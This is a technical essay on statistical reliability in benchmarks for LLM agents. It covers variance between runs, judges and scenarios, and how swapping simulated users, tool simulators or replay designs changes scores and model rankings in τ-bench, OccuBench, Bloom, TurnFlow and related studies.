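Researchers can also estimate how much variation each source contributes by repeating an evaluation at several levels. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) did this for voice agents that handle calls about airline bookings, human resources and IT support. A simulated caller speaks to the agent, and software checks the final state of a database. Judges score other qualities, such as whether the agent was concise and faithful to its policies. For the variance analysis, four voice agents each handled 213 scenarios five times, and the judges scored every conversation three times.

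In simplified form, the statistical model for one agent and one measure is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + r_{ij} + e_{ijk},$$

where $y_{ijk}$ is the score from judgment $k$ of rollout $j$ in scenario $i$. Differences between judgments of one conversation give the variance of $e$. Differences between conversations from one scenario, beyond what the judge accounts for, give the variance of $r$. Differences between scenarios, beyond what the other two account for, give the variance of $s$. The table has the range of each component's share across the agents.

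| Measure | Scenario (%) | Rollout (%) | Judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to policy and facts | 20.9–41.9 | 40.4–65.1 | 14.0–20.6 |
| Progress of the conversation | 4.0–20.9 | 54.4–59.1 | 23.2–36.8 |
| Conciseness | 7.8–26.4 | 42.0–56.7 | 30.4–37.5 |
| Accuracy of the spoken audio | 0.0–21.1 | 69.4–80.4 | 9.5–28.4 |
| Transcription of names and codes | 19.7–26.1 | 68.4–72.0 | 5.5–8.2 |
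| Task completion (database check) | 33.2–47.3 | 52.7–66.8 | none |

On the measures that need a judge, the rollout component accounts for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, the judge for 5.5% to 37.5%, and the scenario component for at most 41.9%. Over all the measures, the scenario component ranges from 0 to 47.3%, with the maximum on task completion, which ordinary code checks. The rollout component is the largest of the three in every case except the faithfulness of GPT-Realtime-1.5, where the scenario component is slightly larger.

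These figures are shares of the total variance, so a larger share can be a smaller amount. For one of the agents, the judge accounts for 37.5% of the variance in conciseness and 20.6% in faithfulness. But the total variance is 0.0076 for conciseness and 0.1458 for faithfulness, so the judge contributes about 0.003 to the first and 0.030 to the second, which means it was noisier on faithfulness.

Some scenarios were also unusually difficult for one agent in particular. In a further analysis, this interaction between agent and scenario accounted for 4% to 18% of the total variance, with a median of 11%. Giving two agents the same scenarios cannot cancel that part of the variation.

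### The user and the target model in the rollout component

Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variation between rollouts to the voice agent. Their data can't establish this, because the simulated caller was also run afresh in every rollout. The measured variation therefore includes both the caller's and the agent's, and the two don't simply add up, since each side responds to the other.

The design restricts the caller, which always opens with the same line and follows a decision tree that determines which offers it accepts. The tools return the same result for the same request, and the harness discards and regenerates conversations in which the caller strays from its instructions. But the caller can follow its instructions in many ways. It may give a confirmation code at once or wait for a second question, and the agent may mishear one spoken version and not another. So the rollout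 component is real variation in the outcome, and an unknown part of that variation comes from the caller.

There is little direct evidence about the caller's role. VitaBench examined 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed and attributed 9.2% of the failures to errors by the simulated user. This shows that simulated users can affect results, but the figure includes only outright mistakes. Harmless differences in wording or timing can also change the outcome, as in the Yusuf Rossi conversation.

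The experiment with split instructions comes closer to separating the two sides, because it varied their temperatures independently. With GPT-4o-mini as the target model at temperature 1.0, lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the gap between good and bad runs from 49.8 to 31.7 points. Lowering it further to 0 brought the gap back up to 38.5, which suggests that the estimates themselves are noisy. For GPT-4o the same change from 1.0 to 0.5 made almost no difference: the gap went from 41.0 to 39.5 points with the target model at temperature 1.0, and stayed at 31.8 with it at 0. With both temperatures at 0, a gap of about 30 points remained. By contrast, when GPT-4o received the whole instruction in one message at temperature 0, the gap was 2.8 points. The user's randomness seems to matter for one target model and hardly at all for the other, while the multi-turn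 format matters for both. (Replacing the simulated user's model is a different kind of change, which the next section covers.)

The average result can stay steady even when individual conversations vary widely. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports three complete reruns for each of two target models, with a new simulated user and a new agent each time. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored a fixed set of transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. A complete rerun includes the judge's variation, so it should vary more than judging alone, but for Kimi it varied less. With only three runs of each kind, this can easily happen by chance. The results support the claim that the total variation was small, but they don't show how much of it came from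 the agent, the user or the judge.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) report a much longer series of reruns in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use a large collection of tools, and kept the same 95 tasks and set-up for 23 complete runs. The score averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The model solved 55 tasks (57.9%) in its worst run and 73 (76.8%) in its best.

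The scoring is unusually variable. On every run, a language model writes a new list of key points that a good solution to each task should cover, and a judge then decides whether the agent's work satisfies the list. The standard for the same task can therefore differ between runs, and the judge can also reach different verdicts in borderline cases.

A spread of almost 19 points looks like a sign that something has gone wrong, but chance alone can produce it. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, and the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be

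$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 points. In 23 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are typically about 3.9 standard deviations apart, which comes to 18 points here. For independent outcomes, 4.7 points is a ceiling. The sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest, for a given average, when all the $p_i$ are equal, so any mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the expected standard deviation.

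The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is above the ceiling of 4.7, but 23 runs are too few to establish that the true value is also above it. Assuming roughly normal scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 4.2 to 7.6 points. Even if the true value were exactly 4.7, a series of 23 runs would have a standard deviation of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time.

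The case for excess variation is stronger if the tasks differ much in difficulty, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. If half the variance came from differences between tasks, the expected standard deviation for independent outcomes would be only 3.3 points, and a result of 5.4 would be very unlikely. Something would then have to be affecting the outcomes of many tasks together within a run, such as a tool server outage of a few hours. Each task's success rate over the 23 runs would show which explanation is more plausible, but Vaghasiya and colleagues report only total scores.

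They also point out that the reruns measure the instability of the whole pipeline, not just the judge. Scoring one stored set of transcripts many times, first with fixed key points and then with new ones, would separate the agent's variation from the scoring's. None of the spread comes from a simulated user, because each LiveMCPBench task is a written request and the benchmark doesn't simulate the person who made it.

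## What happens when the simulated user or the scenarios are replaced

In the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, the model, the tasks and the settings stayed the same, so the scores scattered around a single average. A new simulated user or a new set of scenarios can move that average, and rerunning the test won't remove the shift. Evaluators can't always keep a test unchanged for long, because companies withdraw old models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their experiments, as the original τ-bench paper had, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

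Suppose target model $m$ is tested with simulated user $u$ in run $r$. Its score is

$$S_{mur} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_u + \gamma_{mu} + \varepsilon_{mur}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse than average the target model is. The term $\beta_u$ is how much easier or harder this user makes the test for every target model, and $\gamma_{mu}$ is any extra advantage that one target model gets from one user. Only $\varepsilon$ varies randomly between runs. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by $R$ but does not change $\beta$ or $\gamma$.

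When two target models A and B face the same user, the expected gap between their scores is

$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Au} - \gamma_{Bu}).$$

The term $\beta_u$ cancels, so a new simulated user can move every score by ten points without changing the ranking, provided that the $\gamma$ terms are small compared with the real differences between the models. The same is true of a new set of scenarios or a new model to write them.

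### One agent with four simulated users

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the target model and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench three times with each of four simulated users. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over the three runs.

| Simulated user | GPT-4o's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 ± 3.3 |
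| GPT-4o | 67.8 ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 ± 3.5 |

The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. A high value is more likely because this is the largest of six possible gaps, but a gap of more than three standard errors is still hard to attribute to chance.

These figures also give a rough idea of how little it helps to rerun an evaluation with the same simulated user. If the four models are a sample of all the models an evaluator might have picked, the standard deviation is about 3.8 points between simulated users and about 2.7 between runs with the same user. A score from three runs with one user would then estimate GPT-4o's average over possible users with a standard error of about 4.1 points. Thirty runs with that user would reduce the error only to 3.8, while three runs with each of four users would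 reduce it to 2.0. Four models are too few to estimate the standard deviation between users well, but adding users would help more than adding runs whatever its exact value.

The shift matters most when people compare scores from different papers. For example, a new agent might score 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, and its developers might compare this with a published 67% for GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. The new agent would seem to be 6 points better, but GPT-4o would have scored about 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer.

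It is unclear why Sonnet 4.5 makes the test easier. The model may express the customer's wishes more clearly, or it may have seen the public tasks in training, and Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations. They also tested only one target model, so this can't show whether a different agent would have gained the same 8.9 points.

### Simulated users compared with people

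If four simulated users give four different scores, a test with real people can help show which is closest to the score with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. One was a version of Yusuf Rossi's keyboard and thermostat exchange, which GPT-4o had solved in four of the five runs. Each participant received written instructions for four tasks and talked to GPT-4o in a chat window. The usual τ-bench checks determined whether each conversation had succeeded.

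With the American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time. With the simulated user, the selection of tasks fixed the average at 50%, so the two overall rates are only about 5 points apart. Within the six levels of difficulty, the differences were larger. On the tasks GPT-4o had never solved with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those it had solved three times out of five, with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarize this with a calibration error,

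$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants it was 15.1 points.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulated user. The study sorted tasks by only five runs each, and a task that fails all five may still be solvable. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 1 in 7, or 14%, and tasks with five successes have an average of 86%. New conversations with the same simulated user would then give an expected error of about 8.6 points. The small number of runs can't explain the 39.0%, because the expected rate at that level is 57%, but each level has only three tasks.

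The same problem affects an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite. After five new runs, 11 of the 18 tasks had moved to a different level of difficulty. They took this as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt. Under the same assumption about the tasks, about 11 would also have moved after five new runs with the original prompt.

The differences between groups of people are better established. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single simulated user can't match both groups, so the score it should reproduce depends on which people the evaluator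 has in mind.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a larger study, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench. The people were split into three groups, each of which covered all 165 retail and airline tasks. The target model, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models used as simulated users, up to 77.8%. An evaluator could get 77.8% on every repeat and still be 14 points above the result with people.

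Simulated users seem to make the agent's work easier. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing the user. They were polite in 15.3% of turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated users also tended to give details such as an order number before being asked. When the agent made a mistake, they usually tried another approach, where a person might have complained. GPT-5.2 scored lower with four user models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people, but the study attributes this to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

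Comparisons among the three groups of participants suggest that a calibration error of 6.9 points can be expected between one set of people and another. Two simulated users came close to this, MiniMax-M2.5 with 8.8 and Llama 4 Maverick with 9.4, while GPT-3.5-turbo had an error of 58.2. A simulated user can produce about the right success rates without talking much like a person. MiniMax-M2.5 scored only 48 out of 100 for similarity to people's style of communication, while people scored 87 against each other.

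People are also an imperfect standard, because the participants in both studies were acting out instructions about purchases and flights that weren't theirs. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed human conversations, they blamed the participant alone for 62.2% of the failures. A customer with a real order at stake might have been more careful. Replacing the simulated user with a person also wouldn't fix problems with τ-bench's fixed scoring rule. In the larger study, participants rated 70.6% of the failing conversations as successful, and 33% of the passing conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

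### A different model to write the scenarios or run them

In Bloom, an evaluator can replace the model that writes the scenarios or the one that plays the user. Gupta and colleagues studied the first change with a test for political bias. They asked each of four models to write 100 single-turn scenarios from the same definition, and had another model classify the results. All four spread their questions fairly evenly across topics, but the questions differed in type and political slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative one.

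Smaller changes also had effects. When Claude Opus 4.1 could search the web and the prompt pointed it to the two main American parties' websites, it wrote mainly neutral questions about policy. Giving it two example questions, one from each side of politics, made its questions more charged in both directions. The effect of reasoning effort is less clear, because Gupta and colleagues write that it made no meaningful difference to the scenarios but report in their appendix that turning off extended reasoning gave an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum.

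The experiment ends with the questions, so it doesn't show how much a target model's score would change. A change is likely, because a neutral question about policy gives the model less opportunity to reveal a bias than a question that invites it to take sides.

Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and tested how the choice of model playing the user affects Bloom's scores. They used system prompts to give ordinary models odd habits, then checked whether Bloom could distinguish each altered model from the original. For each of three habits, four different models played the user in the same 50 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts. One habit, "increasing pep", makes a model more and more enthusiastic as the conversation continues. The model with this habit scored about 6 points higher than the original on the 10-point scale with three of the simulated users, but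 only 1 point higher when GPT-5 played the user.

In the notation above, using GPT-5 as the simulated user changed the $\gamma$ terms. Most of the gap between the altered model and the original disappeared, even though both models, the scenarios and the judge stayed the same. The altered model still came out ahead, but two models that differed less to begin with might have been impossible to tell apart.

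### Rankings under a different simulator

Evaluators who know that scores depend on the simulator often argue that the ranking of models is what matters, and that it should stay the same when the simulator changes. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct tests of this. Its benchmark has 382 professional tasks, such as triage in an emergency department, and a language model simulates the workplace software instead of a user. When the target model calls a tool, the simulator generates the response from a description of the system and its starting state. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of eight target models completed under each of three simulators.

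| Target model | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
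| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

The Gemini and Qwen simulators produce rankings of the eight models that agree on the top three and on the order of 24 of the 28 possible pairs (85.7%). Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so Kendall's τ is easier to interpret. This rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, τ is twice the share of agreeing pairs minus 1, which gives 0.71 here.

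Only two of the four disagreements involve mid-ranked models with small performance gaps, although Hu and colleagues describe all four that way. Under the Gemini simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus led DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.3 points and Kimi K2.5 led GLM-5 by 1.5. But Qwen 3.5 Plus also led GLM-5 by 7.3 points, and Kimi K2.5 led last-placed MiniMax M2.7 by 10.2. Under the Qwen simulator, the two larger leads each became a deficit of 2.3 points.

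With 382 tasks, a lead of 10.2 points is about 2.9 standard errors even without the benefit of pairing. Most evaluators would have considered the matter settled. The later deficit of 2.3 points is well within chance, so the results don't show that MiniMax M2.7 is really the better model. They show that a clear lead under one simulator can vanish under another. (This pair stands out partly because it is one of the most extreme of the 28, so a repeat would probably show a smaller change.)

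GPT-5.2 was the strongest target model but a poor simulator. In the triage task, the target model had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. As the simulator, GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, and the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, used one of them and failed. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist out of a staff list. Hu and colleagues had also selected the tasks by checking that they were solvable with the Gemini simulator, so some may have become impossible with GPT-5.2. The average score fell from 67.9% to 29.3%, yet 21 of the 28 pairs of target models kept the order they had under Gemini, while six reversed and one tied. Good agreement between rankings is therefore weak evidence that a simulator works properly.

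### Rankings with new scenarios or settings

*SSP-Bench* tests what happens to a ranking when an evaluator regenerates the test items. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generate prompts for safety, hallucination, privacy and over-refusal, which is the tendency to refuse harmless requests. There is no simulated user. Each run follows the same specification but draws different topics, source material and wording. To compare the rankings from two runs, they define

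$$\text{stability} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

A stability of 0.86 therefore means a Kendall's τ of 0.72. Without ties, the stability score is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order, so 0.86 is almost the same agreement as between OccuBench's Gemini and Qwen simulators. Among 24 models, the number Deniz and colleagues tested, about 39 of the 276 pairs would change order when the suite is regenerated.

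Their selection process should make rankings more stable than plain generation would. It draws on a large pool of candidate prompts and favours those that some models handle well and others badly, which widens the gaps between models.

Deniz and colleagues also compared their generated prompts with existing fixed benchmarks. For safety, the two rankings of the 24 models were unrelated, with a τ of −0.016. The fixed score was an average of nine tests. Seven measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the generated prompts did, and two measured whether its output contains harmful language. When only the seven refusal tests were used, τ rose to 0.670, which means the two rankings agreed on about 84% of model pairs. Deniz and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the disagreement, so it needs to be confirmed on new data. But the size of the change suggests that new items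 preserve a ranking only if they measure the same behaviour as the old ones.

Bloom's settings can change rankings too. Gupta and colleagues measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models while varying one setting at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W. If $n$ models are ranked under $m$ settings, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks with average $\bar{R}$, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

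W is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if the models' rank sums are all equal. The average rank correlation between pairs of settings is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which is easier to interpret than W.

| Setting | Values | W | p-value | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Maximum number of turns | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
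| Evaluator's reasoning effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two settings and more sensitive to the third. The p-values give only limited support for this, because they come from testing the assumption that the rankings are unrelated. A low p-value is evidence against that assumption, but it does little to show whether the rankings agree well enough to be useful.

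Most of the agreement may come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the least biased model in nearly every configuration. If it always ranked last for bias and the order of the other three was random each time, the expected W would be 0.68 with five settings and 0.70 with four, slightly above the observed 0.66 and 0.63. So there is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 is the least biased of the four, but almost none for a stable order among Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The order of those three changed considerably with reasoning effort.

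Bloom ranked four models in the same order as Anthropic's system card, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. But Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts that imitated the system card's test, so the match shows that generated scenarios can reproduce the result of a hand-built test with the same design. With other settings, Bloom's order for the top three could have been different.

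### Simulators that favour one model

Replacing the simulator can also change one model's position in a ranking while leaving most of the others in the same order. This is a particular risk when the simulator is one of the models under test, or closely related to one, since language models acting as judges sometimes rate their own output higher.

OccuBench's results show no clear sign that models score better when they also act as the simulator. Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from fourth place to sixth when it was the simulator. GPT-5.2 came first under its own simulator, but also under the other two. However, OccuBench's simulator only produces the tools' responses, and a separate verifier decides whether the target model has completed the task.

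In some other tests, the score comes from the simulated user. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model handles another person's emotions, for instance after the model has made a mistake and lost the user's trust. The simulated user keeps two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the state of the relationship, and updates both after every reply. The final numbers determine the score. Each scenario has a starting value, a success value and a failure value, which correspond to scores of 0, 1 and −1.

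A small bias can add up quickly in this design. Suppose anger starts at 75 and success means bringing it down to 30. One simulated user lowers its anger by 5 points after each of five good replies and ends at 50, which gives a score of $25/45 \approx 0.56$ on anger. Another lowers it by 8 points each time and ends at 35, for a score of 0.89. If the simulator is this forgiving with every target model, all the scores rise together, but if it is forgiving with only one, perhaps because that model's style resembles its own, that model rises in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 models under two independent simulators and checked the results against people's choices between pairs of models, which gives some protection against this bias.

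The overall correlation between two rankings can easily be high even when one simulator favours a particular model. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If switching simulators moves one model from sixth place to first and leaves the others in order, only five pairs change, and τ is still $1 - 10/105 \approx 0.90$. That usually counts as excellent agreement, even though the two simulators rank different models first. It is safer to look at each model's change separately, and to exclude any model that also plays the user before calculating the correlation.

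Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, created this kind of bias on purpose. They took records of real people using agents to build things like web apps and games, and had a language model replay each person's side with a new agent. In some replays, they told the simulated user to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. This instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing methods they used to check the quality of simulated users detected the bias.

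Favouritism was one of ten faults that Zhou and colleagues introduced into the simulated users. The others included approving broken work, stopping too early and pursuing the wrong goal. The three older methods detected six, five and six of the ten, and users who approved broken work received higher combined scores than unaltered ones. Zhou and colleagues' new set of measures detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the older methods had missed, so it still needs testing on faults chosen by others.

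Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions. They checked how well each one recovered a reference ranking of the agents, how closely its overall behaviour matched that of real users, and how faithfully it kept to the goals and character of the person it was replaying. The simulated user that best recovered the ranking was not the one that most resembled real people, so an evaluator who wants both a trustworthy ranking and realistic conversations has to check for each separately.

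Replacing the judge can cause similar problems when models have close scores. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how human six simulated users sounded. Using a different judge changed the scores and, in some cases, the order of closely matched simulated users.

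## Holding parts of the conversation fixed

A score can depend on which model plays the user, so evaluators sometimes leave less of the conversation to that model. They can write the user's messages in advance, replay them from an earlier conversation, or let a model write them under tight rules. The table orders six designs from most to least fixed.

| Design | What is the same for every target model | What the test loses |
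|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The whole input | All interaction |
| Recorded conversation, with only the last reply tested | Everything before the last reply | The effects of the target model's own earlier replies |
| Replayed user turns | The user's messages, word for word | The fit between those messages and the target model's replies |
| Scripted disclosure | The facts the user gives at each turn, and their wording | The user's reactions and the vagueness of ordinary speech |
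| Fixed scenarios with a live simulated user | The situation, the goal and the rules for the user | Identical messages once the conversation is under way |
| Scenarios regenerated each time | The settings that produce the scenarios | A common set of scenarios |

Bloom's comparison of 16 models used the design in the last row, and τ-bench uses the one above it. Designs higher in the table give the target models more similar inputs, which makes two models easier to compare. But these designs also remove more of what makes a conversation difficult, so the scores may no longer measure how well the models handle conversations.

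### Single prompts and recorded conversations

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements change or pile up over several turns. In one, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop. Over the next few turns, the owner adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the target model has to point out that the bakery can't do all this.

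Chen and colleagues took 320 cases that models had consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's facts and the final request into one message, to see what a single prompt leaves out. Models then passed half of them. They passed the most, 52 of 64, in scenarios where the model has to keep track of changing constraints, such as which dinner guests still have an allergy, and the fewest, 1 of 64, in "goal shift" scenarios, where the user moves on to the details of a plan before it is clear that the plan is basically sound.

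Among conversations that models had passed, more than 90% in the two categories with the best results also passed as single prompts, but only 3 of 22 goal-shift cases did. The single prompt is therefore not just an easier version of the conversation, because it removes some successes as well as some failures. A model that does well on one version may not do well on the other.

A test built on a recorded conversation still has multiple turns, but the earlier replies come from someone other than the target model. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 109 conversations for *CONFETTI* about tasks such as travel booking, with one person playing both the user and the agent. They cut each conversation at the points where the agent calls a tool, which gave 506 test items. For each item, the target model reads the conversation up to that point and must produce the next call.

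This design gives every target model the same input and each item a known correct answer. A model's early mistakes don't affect later items, so an evaluator can see which turns are hard for it. In real use, though, an agent's early mistakes can affect its later turns. In the experiment with split instructions, models often made a bad guess in the first turn and then relied on it, and a test that uses a recorded history doesn't reveal that weakness.

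The history may also help the target model because it contains the annotator's correct calls. A model can copy their format or learn which call usually follows which. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest this as one reason Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations, and they warn that scores on later turns may be inflated. They didn't measure the effect, and their group of longest conversations supplied only 25 examples.

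### When a replayed answer no longer fits

With replayed user turns, the target model writes all its own replies, but the user's messages come from a conversation with a different model. Suppose the customer in the recorded conversation wants to return a kettle. The original agent found two kettles in his orders and asked whether he meant the steel one from March. He answered, "Yes, that one." The agent asked where to send the refund, and he chose his card.

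A new target model finds the same two kettles, infers from the customer's description that he means the steel one, and asks whether he wants the refund on his card or as store credit. The harness plays back the recorded reply, "Yes, that one." The model has made no mistake and has saved the customer a turn, but the reply doesn't answer its question. If the model asks again, the next recorded message happens to answer it, but if the model guesses store credit, it fails.

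A fixed answer that still makes sense can distort the evaluation more. If the new model had asked whether to cancel the whole March order, "Yes, that one" would have sounded like consent. The model would have cancelled the order, and a check of the final database would have counted the cancellation as the model's mistake.

Luo and Gao (2026) make this argument against exact replay in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. They work at Meta on agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses, and they propose a kind of adaptive replay instead. Their software extracts the customer's goals and answers from the original conversation, and a language model then uses them to play the customer. The model must raise every original goal and add no new ones. It keeps the original wording where that still fits and otherwise rephrases as little as possible.

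In the kettle example, the record shows that the customer wanted the money on his card, so the simulated customer can answer the new question correctly. If the target model asks for a serial number that the record doesn't contain, the simulated customer has to say that he doesn't know it.

The drawback is that a model is once again writing the user's messages. Luo and Gao therefore want evaluators to check the simulator before using it to judge any agent. It should preserve the goals, stay in character, write comprehensible messages and give stable results when the agent hasn't changed. They warn that people may prefer a conversation that is invalid as a test, since a simulated customer can sound natural and still leave out one of the goals. Their production studies measure the judges and human reviewers, not the simulator, so their case against exact replay rests on reasoning rather than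 data from those studies.

### Four versions of one test

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of running the same 200 cases. In the scripted version, fixed templates presented the scenario's facts turn by turn, with no language model playing the user.

| Design | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Recorded conversation, with only the last reply tested | 32.5 |
| Replayed user turns | 35.0 |
| Live simulated user | 36.5 |
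| Scripted disclosure | 43.5 |

Scripted disclosure raised the pass rate by 7.0 points over the live user, which is 14 cases. Because the cases match, the strength of this evidence depends on how many of them changed. If $b$ cases passed only with the script and $c$ passed only with the live user, the gap is about

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{14}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

standard errors. That exceeds 1.96 if no more than 51 of the 200 cases changed, and the pass rates alone don't show whether this holds. The gap between replayed turns and the live user is only three cases, so it says little about which is harder.

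The script is probably easier because every fact appears plainly and at the planned moment, while a live user may rephrase a constraint, mention it in passing or leave it out. TurnFlow is meant to test whether a model identifies requirements and keeps to them as a conversation develops. The script makes those requirements easier to identify, so a higher pass rate doesn't make the scripted version a better test.

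Being harder doesn't necessarily make the live version better, because the gap may come partly from realistic difficulty and partly from simulator error. In a manual check of 40 conversations, Chen and colleagues found that their live user had presented the scenario correctly in 35. A target model can't follow a constraint that the user never mentioned, and errors in 5 of 40 conversations would be enough to produce a gap of 7 points. Comparing both versions with real users would show which comes closer to the right pass rate. Chen and colleagues did have people rate the simulated conversations for naturalness, with an average of 4.4 out of 5, but those ratings don't show which pass rate is more accurate.

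Individual cases also changed a lot, even though the averages for replayed turns and the live user were similar. Chen and colleagues looked for scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each with its own live user. They then retested one of the two models with material from the other's conversation. The last column shows how often a verdict changed when a model reused material from its own earlier conversation.

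| Material from the other model's conversation | Fails that became passes (%) | Passes that became fails (%) | Changes with the model's own material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 45.8 | 54.2 | 3.6 |
| Everything before the last reply | 62.5 | 60.4 | 0.0 |

Changes of this size could distort a comparison. Suppose that model A passes 60% of scenarios and model B passes 40%, with 30% passed by both, 30% by A alone and 10% by B alone. An evaluator records A's conversations and replays their user turns to B. If the rates in the table apply, B gains 45.8% of the 30 points that A alone had passed and loses 54.2% of its own 10. Its score becomes

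$$40 + 0.458 \times 30 - 0.542 \times 10 \approx 48.3,$$

and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to less than 12. This assumes that nothing changes in the scenarios where the two models had agreed.

The assumption matters because some verdicts would also change if B had a second conversation with a live user. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs with opposite verdicts, so every change counts as a move towards the other model, whatever caused it. Their controls don't capture this ordinary variation, since they reuse user turns that the model had already faced. If ordinary variation explained all the changes, similar changes in the scenarios where the models had agreed would offset them, and the gap would stay at 20 points on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that replaying a conversation makes the result depend on which model produced the conversation. That is likely, but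 the effect may be smaller than the table suggests.

### Keeping a live user to its instructions

An evaluator can let a simulated user react but restrict how it reacts. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of controlling the user in the same 40 scenarios. When the simulator had the full scenario and could choose what to disclose, it presented 3 scenarios correctly. When it had a separate instruction for each turn, written in advance, it presented 14 correctly. In one of the failures, the user first said that Camp Gamma was the only suitable children's camp, then switched to Camp Beta in the last turn because the plan required it.

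The version that presented 35 correctly splits the work between two language model calls and a set of fixed rules. The first call identifies what the target model has asked and what it has missed in its reply. The rules then choose the simulated user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a fact or raising a constraint. The second call puts that move into words.

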